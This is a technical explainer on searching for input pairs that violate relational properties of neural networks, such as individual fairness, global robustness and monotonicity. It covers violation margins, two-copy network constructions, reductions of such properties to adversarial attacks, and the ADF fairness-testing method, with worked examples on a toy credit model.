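# Searching for input pairs that violate relational properties of neural networks

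## What counts as a violation when a property compares several runs

A relational property of a neural network is a requirement on two or more runs of the network taken together. A bank may require that two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision from its credit model. A carmaker may require that two nearly identical camera images produce nearly identical steering angles. Both requirements restrict only how the outputs for different inputs relate to each other, without specifying which decision or angle is right. Computer scientists also call such requirements hyperproperties, and many formal definitions of fairness and robustness are of this kind.

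A violating pair is a pair of concrete inputs that meet the property's condition on inputs, but for which the network's outputs break its condition on outputs. If there are more than two inputs, they form a violating tuple. Falsification looks for a violating pair by running the network on many candidates, chosen at random or with the help of gradients, evolutionary algorithms or some other guide. In verification, a program tries to prove that no violating pair exists.

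### Runs and tuples of runs

A trained network is a function f that maps an input x, a list of numbers, to an output f(x). A classifier outputs one score per class, and its decision is the class with the highest score. If the network is deterministic, the input alone determines the whole computation, as Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. We can therefore treat a run as one input together with its output.

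An ordinary property applies to each run separately. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) defines it by a set X of inputs and a set Y of permitted outputs. The network satisfies the property if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, and a counterexample is a single x in X whose output falls outside Y. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a credit model that should refuse a loan to anyone without income. One approved applicant with no income violates this property. The paper contrasts it with the expectation that if the model refuses someone a loan, it should still refuse them after their income falls. Finding a violation of that requires two runs, one for each income.

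Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, give the general form for k runs:

for all x₁, …, xₖ: Φ(x₁, …, xₖ) implies Ψ(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)).

A violating tuple makes the input condition Φ true and the output condition Ψ false. Boetius and Leue let Ψ depend on the inputs as well. They need this for Lipschitz continuity, which limits the distance between two outputs to a constant K times the distance between the two inputs.

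The word "hyperproperty" comes from computer security. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), Clarkson and Schneider coined it in 2008 for requirements that cannot be checked by looking at each execution of a system on its own. One of their examples is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance see. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) also defines k-safety. A hyperproperty is k-safe if every system that violates it contains a "bad thing", a set of at most k finite executions that no further executions can repair. When k = 1, this is an ordinary safety property.

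Some requirements on many runs are not k-safety properties for any k. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on a system's mean response time over all its executions. However slow the executions seen so far, enough quick ones can bring the mean back under the limit. Requiring a credit model to approve men and women at equal rates is a similar case, because no two applicants can show that the rates differ. When a k-safety property fails, there are always k inputs that demonstrate the failure, and anyone can run the network on them again to check it, so these properties are suitable targets for search.

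A property can compare many runs. Christakis and colleagues test a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program plays ten games on the original terrain and ten more, with the same random seeds, on a lower surface that gives it more time to land. It should land successfully at least as many times on the lower surface. They count each game as one run, so this is a 20-safety property. One test case for a k-safety property consists of k concrete inputs.

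### Why single inputs cannot reveal the fault

Suppose a credit model computes the score

s(u, p) = u − 5 + 0.5p,

where u, a number from 0 to 10, summarises the applicant's finances and p, either 0 or 1, encodes a protected attribute, meaning a feature that should not change the decision. The model approves the loan when s is above 0. Applicants with p = 0 then need a u above 5, and applicants with p = 1 need only a u above 4.5. The two decisions for the same u differ exactly when u lies in (4.5, 5], which is 5% of the range.

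Take u = 4.8. The score is −0.2 with p = 0, so the model refuses, and 0.3 with p = 1, so it approves. Either run alone could come from a model that does not discriminate by p. A model that refuses everybody would refuse at (4.8, 0), and one that approves everybody would approve at (4.8, 1). A test that inspects runs one at a time therefore has no ground for flagging either. Only a model that discriminates by p could produce both runs. Boetius and Leue make the same point about robustness, where the inputs form a counterexample only as a pair.

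Even if a model correctly classifies hundreds of labelled applicants, the test reveals no violation unless it includes the same u with both values of p. A single run is enough only when the other output is known in advance. For example, local robustness requires every input within a small distance of a fixed input x to get the same class as x. Since the class of x is known, one run on a nearby input shows whether it is a counterexample.

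A relational property can also hold even though every input fails by itself. Banerjee and Singh describe this case for an attacker who must apply the same perturbation to several inputs. In the credit model, suppose two applicants have p = 0 and the attacker can shift u by up to 1.5 in either direction. The model rightly approves the first applicant, who has u = 6, and rightly refuses the second, who has u = 4. A shift of −1.5 turns the approval into a refusal, and a shift of +1.5 turns the refusal into an approval. No single shift does both, because the approval flips only for shifts of −1 or less and the refusal only for shifts above 1. A verifier that examines the applicants separately finds that the attacker can fool the model on each, so it cannot prove that no single shift fools the model on both.

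### Four properties in one format

The table defines each of four common relational properties by an input condition, an output condition and a tuple size. The fairness row follows the definition of individual discrimination in *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022), and the robustness row follows the definition in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

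| Property | Input condition | Output condition | Tuple size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness (no individual discrimination) | x and x′ agree in all unprotected attributes and differ in the protected ones | Same decision for x and x′ | 2 |
| Global robustness | x and x′ lie anywhere in the domain, and no coordinate differs by more than ε | The chosen output differs by at most δ | 2 |
| Monotonicity in feature i | x′ has a feature i at least as large as x and agrees with x in all other features | The chosen output for x′ is not below the one for x | 2 |
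| Robustness to one shared perturbation | Given inputs x₁, …, xₖ all receive the same change d, with no coordinate of d above ε in size | At least one of the k changed inputs still gets its correct label | k |

Khedr and Shoukry treat individual discrimination as a special case of a broader property, in which two people count as similar when each feature i differs by no more than its own tolerance δᵢ. Setting the tolerance to zero for every unprotected attribute gives the first row. If the protected attribute has more than two values, Boetius and Leue compare one input for each value, so an attribute with five values gives a tuple of five inputs. Leaving ties aside, a pair is still enough to prove a violation, because if the five decisions are not all the same, at least two of them differ. Boetius and Leue also warn that a developer can satisfy this property trivially by withholding the protected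 attribute from the network, and that doing so does not make the network's decisions fair in the real world.

In the robustness row, the output condition limits a numerical difference. If it required equal labels instead, almost every useful classifier would violate the property. Any two points of a connected domain can be joined by a chain of points with steps no longer than ε, so if no step may change the label, the whole domain must have one label. In the credit model, for example, u = 5 and u = 5.001 with p = 0 get different decisions, and some such pair exists at any boundary between classes. Athavale and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring equal labels only when the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs.

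A small error in the input condition can change the property completely. The monotonicity formula in Boetius and Leue constrains only feature i, so the other features can differ between the two inputs. The credit model's score rises with u when p is fixed, but the model still violates the formula as written (with the direction reversed, so that the score should rise with u). Going from u = 4.8 and p = 1 to u = 4.9 and p = 0 lowers the score from 0.3 to −0.1. Christakis and colleagues avoid this problem by copying the first input and changing a single feature to get the second. The condition can also be too strict. Khedr and Shoukry define similarity with "at most δᵢ" but write their set of counterexamples with "less than δᵢ". If a tolerance is zero, no pair satisfies the strict version, so a program that implemented it literally would find every network fair.

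For the shared perturbation, the output condition in the table is the weakest useful one. Banerjee and Singh seek the worst-case accuracy over the k inputs, and a user can instead require that nine out of ten inputs keep their correct labels.

### Violated, holds, unknown

Falsification can miss a violation that exists. In the credit model, a tester might draw u uniformly at random and run the model on each draw with both values of p. A draw misses the interval (4.5, 5] with probability 0.95, so fifty independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95⁵⁰, about 0.077. About one tester in thirteen would therefore see fifty matching pairs of decisions from a model that discriminates. (Drawing two complete applicants independently would be even worse, since they would almost never have the same u.) A model this small can be verified with a line of algebra. The decisions differ exactly when s(u,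 0) ≤ 0 and s(u, 1) > 0, which gives the whole interval.

The algebra is impractical for real networks, and verifiers differ in what they guarantee. A sound verifier answers "holds" only when the property does hold. Many sound verifiers replace the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to compute. If every output in the larger set meets the output condition, so does every output of the network. If some do not, the network may never produce them, so the verifier cannot tell whether the property holds. A complete verifier can always prove a property that holds, given enough time. Boetius and Leue instead call a verifier sound if both its "holds" and its "violated" answers are correct, and complete if it terminates. Completeness takes a lot of computation. Khedr and Shoukry point out that finding a violating pair is NP-hard in general, and Banerjee and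 Singh point out that an exact encoding of k runs can need k times as many integer variables as one run, with computation that grows exponentially in the number of those variables.

"Violated" is the easiest answer for an outsider to check. One genuine violating pair refutes the property, whatever method produced it, but doesn't show how many others exist or how often they would occur in use. A verifier that works with an enlarged set of outputs may return a spurious counterexample, a pair whose outputs are acceptable when the real network is run on it. Fukuda and colleagues recommend running the real network to check for this. In experiments for *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), an earlier and coarser verifier often reported violations, and manual inspection found the reported pair to be spurious in every case where the paper's new tool had proved the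 property.

The annual competition for verifiers builds this asymmetry into its rules. When two tools disagree, the one that answered "violated" must supply an input that proves it, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers run the network on that input, and since 2026 the input must satisfy the input condition exactly, with no allowance for rounding. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing.

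Tools often print "sat" or "unsat", which are easy to read backwards. The query describes a counterexample, so "sat" (satisfiable) means that a violating tuple exists, and "unsat" means that none does. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) encode two runs of a network made of Boolean gates as one logical formula in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, and an "unsat" from the solver is their proof of fairness. The standard query language for verifiers could not express two applications of the same network until version 2.0, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. Before that, users had to merge the copies into a single model file.

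Only a sound verifier can justify the answer "holds", and that answer covers only the domain and conditions in the query. For example, if the bank restricts u to the range from 6 to 10, individual fairness holds for the credit model because every score there is at least 1. The proof may also concern a slightly different network from the one in use. Roy and colleagues note that many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network computes with rounded ones, so small rounding differences can invalidate a proof. Finally, the verifier may have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains networks trained to have 206 planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks do not easily find, and it exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

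A result of "unknown" doesn't show whether the property holds. A verifier returns it when its approximation is too coarse or it runs out of time. A search that ends without finding a violating pair, as the fifty draws of u did, must also return "unknown".

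## Turning a relational property into a search problem

When a tester draws applicants at random, a draw that finds no violation doesn't help choose the next one. A guided search needs a way to change a pair without breaking the input condition, and a score for how close a pair comes to violating the property. The tester has to choose both before picking a search algorithm.

### Building pairs that satisfy the input condition

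For individual fairness, the search varies one set of unprotected features n and two protected values p and p′. Any choice gives two applicants, (n, p) and (n, p′), with the same unprotected features, as the property requires.

For global robustness, the variables are an input x and a change d, with every coordinate of d between −ε and ε. The second input x′ is x + d clipped to the domain, which means that any coordinate outside the domain is moved to the nearest permitted value. Since x lies in the domain, clipping never moves the second input farther from x, so the pair stays valid. The search can still reach every valid pair (x, x′) by setting d = x′ − x. For monotonicity, the variables are x and a step t ≥ 0, which the program adds to feature i.

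The same pair of inputs can be described in several ways. One method in *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness* (Hu, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a centre c and an offset Δ, which give the pair c + Δ and c − Δ. The centre can move without any distance limit. The method sets every coordinate of Δ to ε/2 or −ε/2, so it only proposes pairs that differ by exactly ε in every coordinate.

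The alternative is to leave both inputs free and subtract a penalty when they break the input condition. Consider a fair version of the credit model, with the score u − 5 for everyone. Let the search vary the finances u and u′ of two applicants separately, so that it looks for a refusal at u and an approval at u′. Suppose it maximises

min(u′ − 5, 5 − u) − λ(u′ − u)².

The first term is positive when the model refuses one applicant and approves the other, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The objective is largest when u′ − u = 1/(4λ). With λ = 1, the search ends at u = 4.875 and u′ = 5.125. The objective is positive there even though the model is fair, because the applicants' different finances lead to different decisions. A larger λ shrinks the gap between u and u′ but never removes it. A penalty on the absolute difference would remove the gap once λ exceeds ½, but the tester has to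 know that threshold, which depends on the network.

Penalties are still useful when the input condition is hard to build into the search. The gradient-based search for unfair examples in *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) has a penalty parameter, and an auditor chooses the metric that determines which people count as similar. *Individual Fairness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains why the shape of the metric matters. If the metric gives each feature its own weight, the attack can scale its step feature by feature and is certain to stay among similar people. If the metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between features, the similar people form a tilted ellipsoid, and the program has to check that the step hasn't landed outside it. A constraint solver can enforce the condition exactly. *SMiLE* (2025), a method for making networks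 satisfy relational properties, gives its solver hard limits on each input and on the difference between the two, and maximises the size of the violation within those limits.

### The violation margin

Maximising the gap between the two scores can fail to find a fairness violation. In the credit model, the gap is s(u, 1) − s(u, 0) = 0.5 for every u, so its gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. A gap that varies can be worse, because it can lead the search to a pair that gets the same decision. If the protected attribute added 0.1pu to the score instead of 0.5p, the gap would be largest at u = 10, where the model approves both applicants.

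What matters is whether the two scores lie on opposite sides of zero. A violation margin measures this directly. It is a number computed from the outputs of a pair that is positive when the pair breaks the property and grows with the size of the breach. For an approval at p = 1 and a refusal at p = 0, the margin is

m(u) = min(s(u, 1), −s(u, 0)) = min(u − 4.5, 5 − u).

At u = 2 the margin is −2.5 and its slope is +1, so the search should increase u. With steps of 0.4 it visits these points:

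| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| m(u) | −2.5 | −2.1 | −1.7 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The seventh step reaches a violation, but this depends on the step size. With steps of 0.8, the search goes from 4.4 to 5.2, where the slope of −1 sends it back to 4.4, and it repeats this cycle forever without landing in the violating interval.

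Margins for other properties follow from their output conditions. If a violation requires all of several conditions, the margin is the minimum of their margins, and if any one condition is enough, it is the maximum. Boetius and Leue prove that this rule works for every combination of "and" and "or" over comparisons of outputs, once the formula is written as alternatives joined by "or", each made up of conditions joined by "and". The table applies the rule to the four properties defined earlier.

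| Property | Variables of the search | Inputs to the network | Violation margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness, two classes | n, p, p′ with p ≠ p′ | (n, p) and (n, p′) | min(s(n, p′), −s(n, p)) |
| Global robustness | x and d | x and x′ = clip(x + d) | absolute value of f(x) − f(x′), minus δ |
| Monotonicity in feature i | x and t ≥ 0 | x and x′, which is x with t added to feature i | f(x) − f(x′) |
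| Robustness to one shared perturbation | d | x₁ + d, …, xₖ + d | smallest value, over the k inputs, of the best wrong score minus the correct score |

The fairness margin covers only one direction, so the search must also try p and p′ swapped. For the shared perturbation, the program should limit d itself, because clipping each input separately would change d for some inputs and not for others.

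With two of these margins, the search can get stuck when the two inputs are equal. In the global robustness margin, the inputs are identical at d = 0. The absolute value has a kink there, and common software returns a gradient of zero, so a search that starts there cannot move. Hu and colleagues avoid this by adding a little random noise to the first image to get the second. The monotonicity margin is always 0 at t = 0. Wherever the network's output rises with feature i, the search can raise the margin to 0 by shrinking t, and it then stops at a pair of equal inputs. Setting a minimum value for t prevents this.

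The tester should compute the margin from the scores before any final squashing function. A sigmoid, for example, converts a score to a probability and moves the decision threshold from 0 to 0.5. This doesn't change the decisions, but at a score of −20 the sigmoid's slope is about two billionths, which makes the gradient nearly useless.

The minimum also has a drawback: only the smaller of its two arguments affects the gradient, so a step may improve one condition while making the other worse. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) describes the same problem for the maximum, where the losing branch receives no gradient. Researchers who translate logic into training objectives therefore look for a property called shadow-lifting. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) defines this property as the requirement that, when all conditions are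 equally well satisfied, improving any one of them improves the score of the conjunction. The minimum does not meet this requirement. In the experiments of *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026), fuzzy logics, most of which lack the property, consistently did worse than logics that have it. These experiments tested network training, so they are only indirect evidence about searching for inputs.

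A simple substitute for min(a, b) is min(a, 0) + min(b, 0). It is negative when either condition for a violation fails and zero when both hold. If both fail, both contribute to the gradient. However, all violations score zero, so the search cannot distinguish large violations from small ones.

Another shortcut is to maximise a single output. For a condition such as "output i is at most output j", Das and Mohalik (2021), in *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, maximise only output i. On 45 small collision-avoidance networks, their method found every violation that the verifiers reported. In the credit model, the shortcut could mean maximising s(u, 1), one of the two scores. A search that starts at u = 6 would then climb to u = 10 and never come near the violating interval.

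### Whole numbers, categories and domain limits

A gradient step treats every feature as a continuous number, but many features are integers or categories. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) lists the constraints that a search over pairs must include: lower and upper bounds for continuous features, a finite set of values for integer and categorical features, and exactly one active entry in each one-hot code. A one-hot code has one input per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 elsewhere. Without these constraints, a solver may return inputs that don't describe a possible person.

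Protected attributes usually have few values, so a program can try every combination. For example, five values of race and two of sex give ten combinations, which form 45 pairs. Ten runs of the network, all with the same unprotected features, are enough to compare every pair.

For the remaining discrete features, the program can take a gradient step and round to the nearest valid value, but it must then run the network again because rounding can remove the violation. Suppose that u takes only even values. The search above still ends at u = 4.8, but the property holds for every applicant with an even u. If u can take any whole value, the only violation is at u = 5, where the model refuses the applicant with p = 0, whose score is exactly 0, and approves the one with p = 1. The margin there is 0, so a program that reports only positive margins would miss this violation. The program should therefore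 use the margin to guide the search and the deployed decision rule to determine whether a pair violates the property.

Rounding can also break the input condition. If ε = 0.5, the inputs 4.4 and 4.6 are close enough, but they round to 4 and 5, which differ by more than ε. Rounding x to a valid value and d towards zero avoids this. For one-hot codes, a gradient step may produce fractional values, such as 0.7 for teacher and 0.3 for nurse, so the program should switch between complete categories and compare the margins.

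Scaling is another common source of mistakes. If the network receives u divided by 10, the whole numbers become multiples of 0.1, a step of 0.4 becomes 0.04, and the limits and ε must also be divided by 10. Huang and colleagues accept either representation, as long as the constraints match it.

### Two copies of the network, one input

Most attacks and verifiers are designed for one network with one input. A two-copy network fits a pair of inputs into this form by running two copies of the original network side by side and joining the inputs into one longer input. PyFair, the fairness-testing tool of Huang and colleagues, builds this two-copy network explicitly.

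Let each layer k of the original network compute σ(Wᵏz + bᵏ), where z is the layer's input and σ its activation function. Split the columns of the first weight matrix into W_P for the protected features and W_N for the others. The two-copy network takes the input (p, n, p′), and its weight matrices are

```
first layer:    [ W_P  W_N   0  ]      later layers:   [ Wᵏ   0 ]
                [  0   W_N  W_P ]                      [ 0   Wᵏ ]
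```

Each bias vector appears twice, once per copy. In the first layer, both copies receive the same n. In later layers, the zeros prevent either copy from affecting the other. A final node compares the two decisions and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree.

The credit model has a single layer with W_P = 0.5, W_N = 1 and bias −5. For the input (p, u, p′) = (0, 4.8, 1), the upper row gives 4.8 − 5 = −0.2 and the lower row gives 4.8 + 0.5 − 5 = 0.3. The decisions differ, so the final node outputs 1.

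Huang and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic classifier, this construction neither loses nor adds violations. Let D be the set of valid inputs, and let D₂ contain every (p, n, p′) for which (p, n) and (p′, n) are both in D and p ≠ p′. Then the original classifier has a violating pair if and only if the two-copy network outputs 1 somewhere in D₂. This follows from the definitions. A violating pair gives a point (p, n, p′) in D₂ where the final node outputs 1, and any such point gives two valid inputs with different decisions.

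The final node suits PyFair, which passes its conditions to a constraint solver. A gradient search cannot use it, because its output stays flat at 0 until it jumps to 1. Replacing the comparison with a violation margin fixes this. There is also no need to store the large matrices, since running the original network on a batch of two inputs gives the same scores.

Boetius and Leue generalise the construction to other relational properties by adding two small auxiliary networks. The first maps a point w in a box to a tuple of inputs x₁, …, xᵥ that satisfy the input condition. Each input then passes through its own copy of the network under test. The second auxiliary network takes the resulting outputs and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the output condition holds. They prove that the property holds if and only if the combined network's output is at least 0 for every w in the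 box. The negative of this output is therefore a violation margin, and any program that can minimise a network's output over a box can search for violations.

Boetius and Leue build the auxiliary networks by hand from standard parts, without training, so that they express the conditions exactly. The maximum max(a, b), for example, equals ReLU(a − b) + b, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Minimum, absolute value and clipping can be built from this, which is enough to express global robustness. The generator takes x and d and returns x and the clipped x + d, and the checker subtracts the largest output difference from the permitted one. For fairness, the generator copies x once for each value of the protected attribute. The checker also receives the inputs, which it needs for Lipschitz continuity. The paper contains no experiments. Its construction is meant for verifiers but works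 equally well for search.

### Using ordinary adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack looks for a small change to an input that changes the predicted class. Many fast attacks exist, but they cannot directly handle a condition such as "if the probability of a collision is at most 0.1, the steering angle stays within 5 degrees". *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer) translates such properties into the form that attacks accept. Its tool, DNNF, works in four steps.

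1. It negates the property and writes the result as a list of alternatives, each a set of linear inequalities over inputs and outputs. The steering property gives two alternatives, one for each direction in which the angle can be too large. Each alternative becomes a separate problem.
2. It adds a layer in front of the network that maps the unit cube, in which every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, onto the box of permitted inputs.
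3. It adds two layers behind the network. In the first, each neuron computes by how much one inequality fails, or 0 if it is satisfied. The second adds these amounts up and compares the sum with a constant 0.
4. It asks an attack to find a point in the cube where the sum is 0. At such a point all the inequalities of the negated property hold, so the original property fails.

The extended network classifies each input as "no violation" or "violation", and the property is now ordinary robustness, which requires every point of the cube to be classified as "no violation". Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when the properties of all the new problems hold. To turn "less than" into "at most", the proof needs a largest representable number below any given bound, which exists for floating-point numbers but not for real numbers.

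In the two-copy credit model, one alternative is that the model refuses at p = 0 and approves at p = 1. The sum for this alternative is ReLU(u − 5) + ReLU(4.5 − u), ignoring the tiny adjustment for the strict inequality. It is 2.5 at u = 2, falls as u rises and reaches 0 in the violating interval, so an attack that reduces the sum moves in the same direction as the margin search.

Shriver and colleagues combine several networks into one large network by joining their inputs and outputs. The linear inequalities can then relate the two inputs, for example by requiring u = u′. But if the tester states the condition this way, it ends up in the layers after the network and acts like a penalty, and an attack would have to satisfy the equality exactly. The published tool also accepts only boxes as input conditions. Placing a generator in the style of Boetius and Leue in front of the network solves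 both problems, because the generator's input is a box and every pair it produces is valid.

Shriver and colleagues tested five attacks and a fuzzer, TensorFuzz, which mutates inputs at random, against four verifiers with a limit of one hour per problem. They counted the violations that each group found:

| Benchmark | Problems | Verifiers together | Attacks and fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE, steering for a self-driving car | 100 | 33 | 82, including all 33 |
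| MNIST, handwritten digits | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet, control of a small drone | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The median time to find a violation, over all benchmarks and search methods, was 16 seconds. On the DAVE problems, the median was 20.2 seconds for a network with 10,277 neurons and 20.7 seconds for one with 82,669. No single attack was always best, but projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps from a random start and stays inside the permitted region, did well throughout. DeepFool found 44 violations on the smaller DAVE network and none on the larger one, possibly because of its default settings. Shriver and colleagues therefore recommend running several attacks in parallel and stopping at the first success.

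All three benchmarks in the table consist of properties of single runs. A fourth benchmark comes closest to a relational property, with 291 problems that test whether two different image classifiers agree on the same input. PGD found the most violations, and three other methods each found at least one violation that no other method found. None of the verifiers could run on these problems, but verifier support has since expanded. The 2026 verification competition included a monotonicity benchmark with 50 instances, and Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier PyRAT now handles several networks and inputs in one query. DNNF is still in use, and *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses it to attack networks that imitate a physical system.

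### What the reduction costs the search

A correct reduction preserves the existence of violations and lets the tester convert any solution back into concrete inputs. This conversion also needs testing. Shriver's newer tool, Agate, merges all the alternatives into a single model. It came last of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, and Ladner and colleagues report his explanation that a late bug in the code for processing counterexamples had produced invalid ones and contributed to the result.

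Turning a relational property into a search problem can make violations harder to find. Global robustness doubles the number of variables, so a camera network with 30,000 inputs requires a search over 60,000 variables. This affects random methods most. TensorFuzz found more violations than any other search method on collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, but none on the DAVE networks with 30,000. Fairness adds far fewer variables because only the protected features appear twice. Searching for a single perturbation shared by k fixed images adds no variables, but each step takes k runs of the network.

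The added layers can also create flat regions. In the other alternative in the credit model, where the model approves at p = 0 and refuses at p = 1, the sum is ReLU(5 − u) + ReLU(u − 4.5). This equals 0.5 everywhere between 4.5 and 5 and is larger outside. An attack that follows the slope downward ends up in this interval, where the gradient is zero. No violation exists in this case, but the gradient would also be zero on a plateau with a violation just beyond it, so it cannot be used to tell the two cases apart. Clipping also creates flat regions, because once a coordinate of x + d has passed the limit of the domain, small changes to that coordinate of d do not change the pair. Many choices of d can therefore give the same pair, and the number of solutions found can exceed the number of different violating pairs.

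Roy and colleagues object that merging the copies into one model file prevents a verifier from reusing the bounds it has computed for one copy on the other, and that the merged file is not the one in use. Their query language instead lets the user declare that two networks are equal. Some verifiers, such as that of Fukuda and colleagues, also bound the difference between corresponding neurons directly. A search can run the deployed network once for each input and compute the margin outside the network, so it needs none of these techniques.

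## Gradient search for individual discrimination

Most gradient searches for individual discrimination build on ADF, the Adversarial Discrimination Finder. Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (2020) for networks that take tabular personal data as input, and extended it to text in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021). ADF changes only the unprotected features and gives them the same values in both inputs, so every pair it generates meets the input condition. It computes one gradient for each input and combines the two using a rule based on their signs, without a violation margin.

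The search has two phases. The global phase starts from records in the training data and moves each one towards the decision boundary until it reaches a discriminatory input, one whose decision changes when only its protected attributes change. The local phase then makes small changes to each discriminatory input to find many more. Zhang and colleagues include the local phase because they want thousands of examples for retraining the network. A tester who only wants to refute the property can stop when the global phase finds its first discriminatory input.

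### The global phase of ADF

ADF clusters the training data and takes starting records, called seeds, from the clusters in turn so that the seeds vary. For each seed x, it repeats the following steps up to ten times.

1. Run the network on x with every other combination of protected values. If any decision differs from the decision for x, record x and stop.
2. Otherwise, choose as the counterpart x′ the variant whose output differs most from the output for x.
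3. Compute g and g′, the gradients at x and x′ of the loss for the label of x. This loss is large when the network gives the label a low probability, so raising it pushes an input towards the other decision.
4. Compare the signs of g and g′ for each unprotected feature. Where they agree, move the feature by one unit in that direction. Where they disagree, leave it alone.
5. Clip each feature to its permitted range and return to step 1 with the new x.

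Zhang and colleagues illustrate the steps with Census Income, a dataset of 32,561 training records for predicting whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. Each record has 13 features coded as whole numbers. The protected attribute is gender, the ninth feature, coded as 1 for male and 0 for female.

```
seed x        [4, 0, 6, 6,  0, 1,  2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 40, 100]
counterpart   [4, 0, 6, 6,  0, 1,  2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 40, 100]
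direction     [0, 1, 0, 0, -1, 1, -1, 0, 1, 0, 0,  1,  -1]
new x         [4, 1, 6, 6,  0, 2,  1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 41,  39]
```

The network makes the same decision for the seed and its counterpart. One step later, it makes different decisions for the man described by the new x and the otherwise identical woman, so the global phase ends for this seed.

In this example, the step would lower the fifth entry from 0 to −1, and clipping returns it to 0. The last entry is the person's native country, where 100 stands for a missing value and 39 is the highest valid code. A step of −1 gives 99, which clipping reduces to 39, so the missing value is replaced with a specific country. The printed direction also has a 1 for gender, although the algorithm is supposed to skip protected features. Gender stays the same here only because it is already at its maximum, so clipping undoes the step.

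Step 3 can move the search in the wrong direction when the network misclassifies x, because the paper defines the label of x as the true label. If the network refuses an applicant whose true label is "approve", raising the loss for "approve" pushes both inputs further into the refusal region, away from the decision boundary. An implementation should use the network's decision on x instead.

### Why ADF moves both inputs

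An ordinary adversarial attack would change x alone until the model's decision flips, and the tester would then try other protected values. This fails for every refused applicant with p = 0 in the credit model from earlier, whose score is u − 5 + 0.5p. The attack stops only once u is above 5, where the model also approves the applicant with p = 1. The violations lie between 4.5 and 5, but the attack doesn't stop there because the model still refuses the applicant with p = 0.

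ADF checks the pair after every step, so it can stop as soon as the two inputs get different labels. When a protected attribute has nine values, an input has eight possible counterparts. Choosing the one whose output differs most from the input's also helps, because it usually leaves the widest gap between the points where the two inputs cross the decision boundary.

The rule about signs has a weaker justification. Zhang and colleagues want to increase the difference between the two outputs, and they argue that the two gradients cancel where their signs agree, which suggests a local minimum of the difference. But gradients of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sign and don't cancel. Changing the features whose gradients have opposite signs would increase the difference fastest, and ADF doesn't change those features. The rule makes more sense as a way of bringing both inputs to the boundary. While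 the model refuses both applicants, the violation margin min(s(x′), −s(x)) depends only on x′, so a search on that margin can use every feature that raises the score of x′, whatever its effect on the score of x.

The direct evidence for considering both inputs comes from experiments on text, where ADF replaces the word on which the two gradients differ most with a similar word. Over 16 combinations of dataset, network type and protected attribute, it found 22% more discriminatory texts on average than the same attack applied to x alone, and 18% more with a second attack, HotFlip. This supports using two gradients, but not the sign rule for tables, because the text version selects where the gradients disagree rather than where they agree.

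### The local phase of ADF

Once the two decisions differ, the aim is reversed. The local phase tries to change the pair without moving either input across the boundary, so it prefers features with little influence on the output. Each unprotected feature i gets the weight

wᵢ = 1 / (|gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|),

and protected features get 0. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. ADF draws one feature with these probabilities, moves it up or down by one unit at random, clips the result and runs the check again. It makes up to 1,000 such attempts around each global find.

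For the pair found above, the twelfth feature, hours worked per week, has a 0.612 probability of being drawn because it barely affects the output. Native country comes next with 0.131, and no other feature has more than 0.075. ADF draws the weekly hours, lowers them from 41 to 40, and finds that the result is still discriminatory.

### ADF against its predecessors

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Aequitas, which learns a single set of feature probabilities for all inputs, and with symbolic generation, which approximates the network by a decision tree and solves for new inputs. (They left out Themis, which samples at random, because earlier work had found it much less effective.) The networks were small, with six fully connected layers and at most 20 input features. The results for gender on Census Income are typical:

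| Measure | Aequitas | Symbolic generation | ADF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds among 1,000 inputs in the global phase | 37 | 54 | 334 |
| Finds among 1,000 local attempts per seed, with the same seeds for all | 189 | 210 | 321 |
| Seconds to produce 1,000 finds | 158 | 2,128 | 79 |

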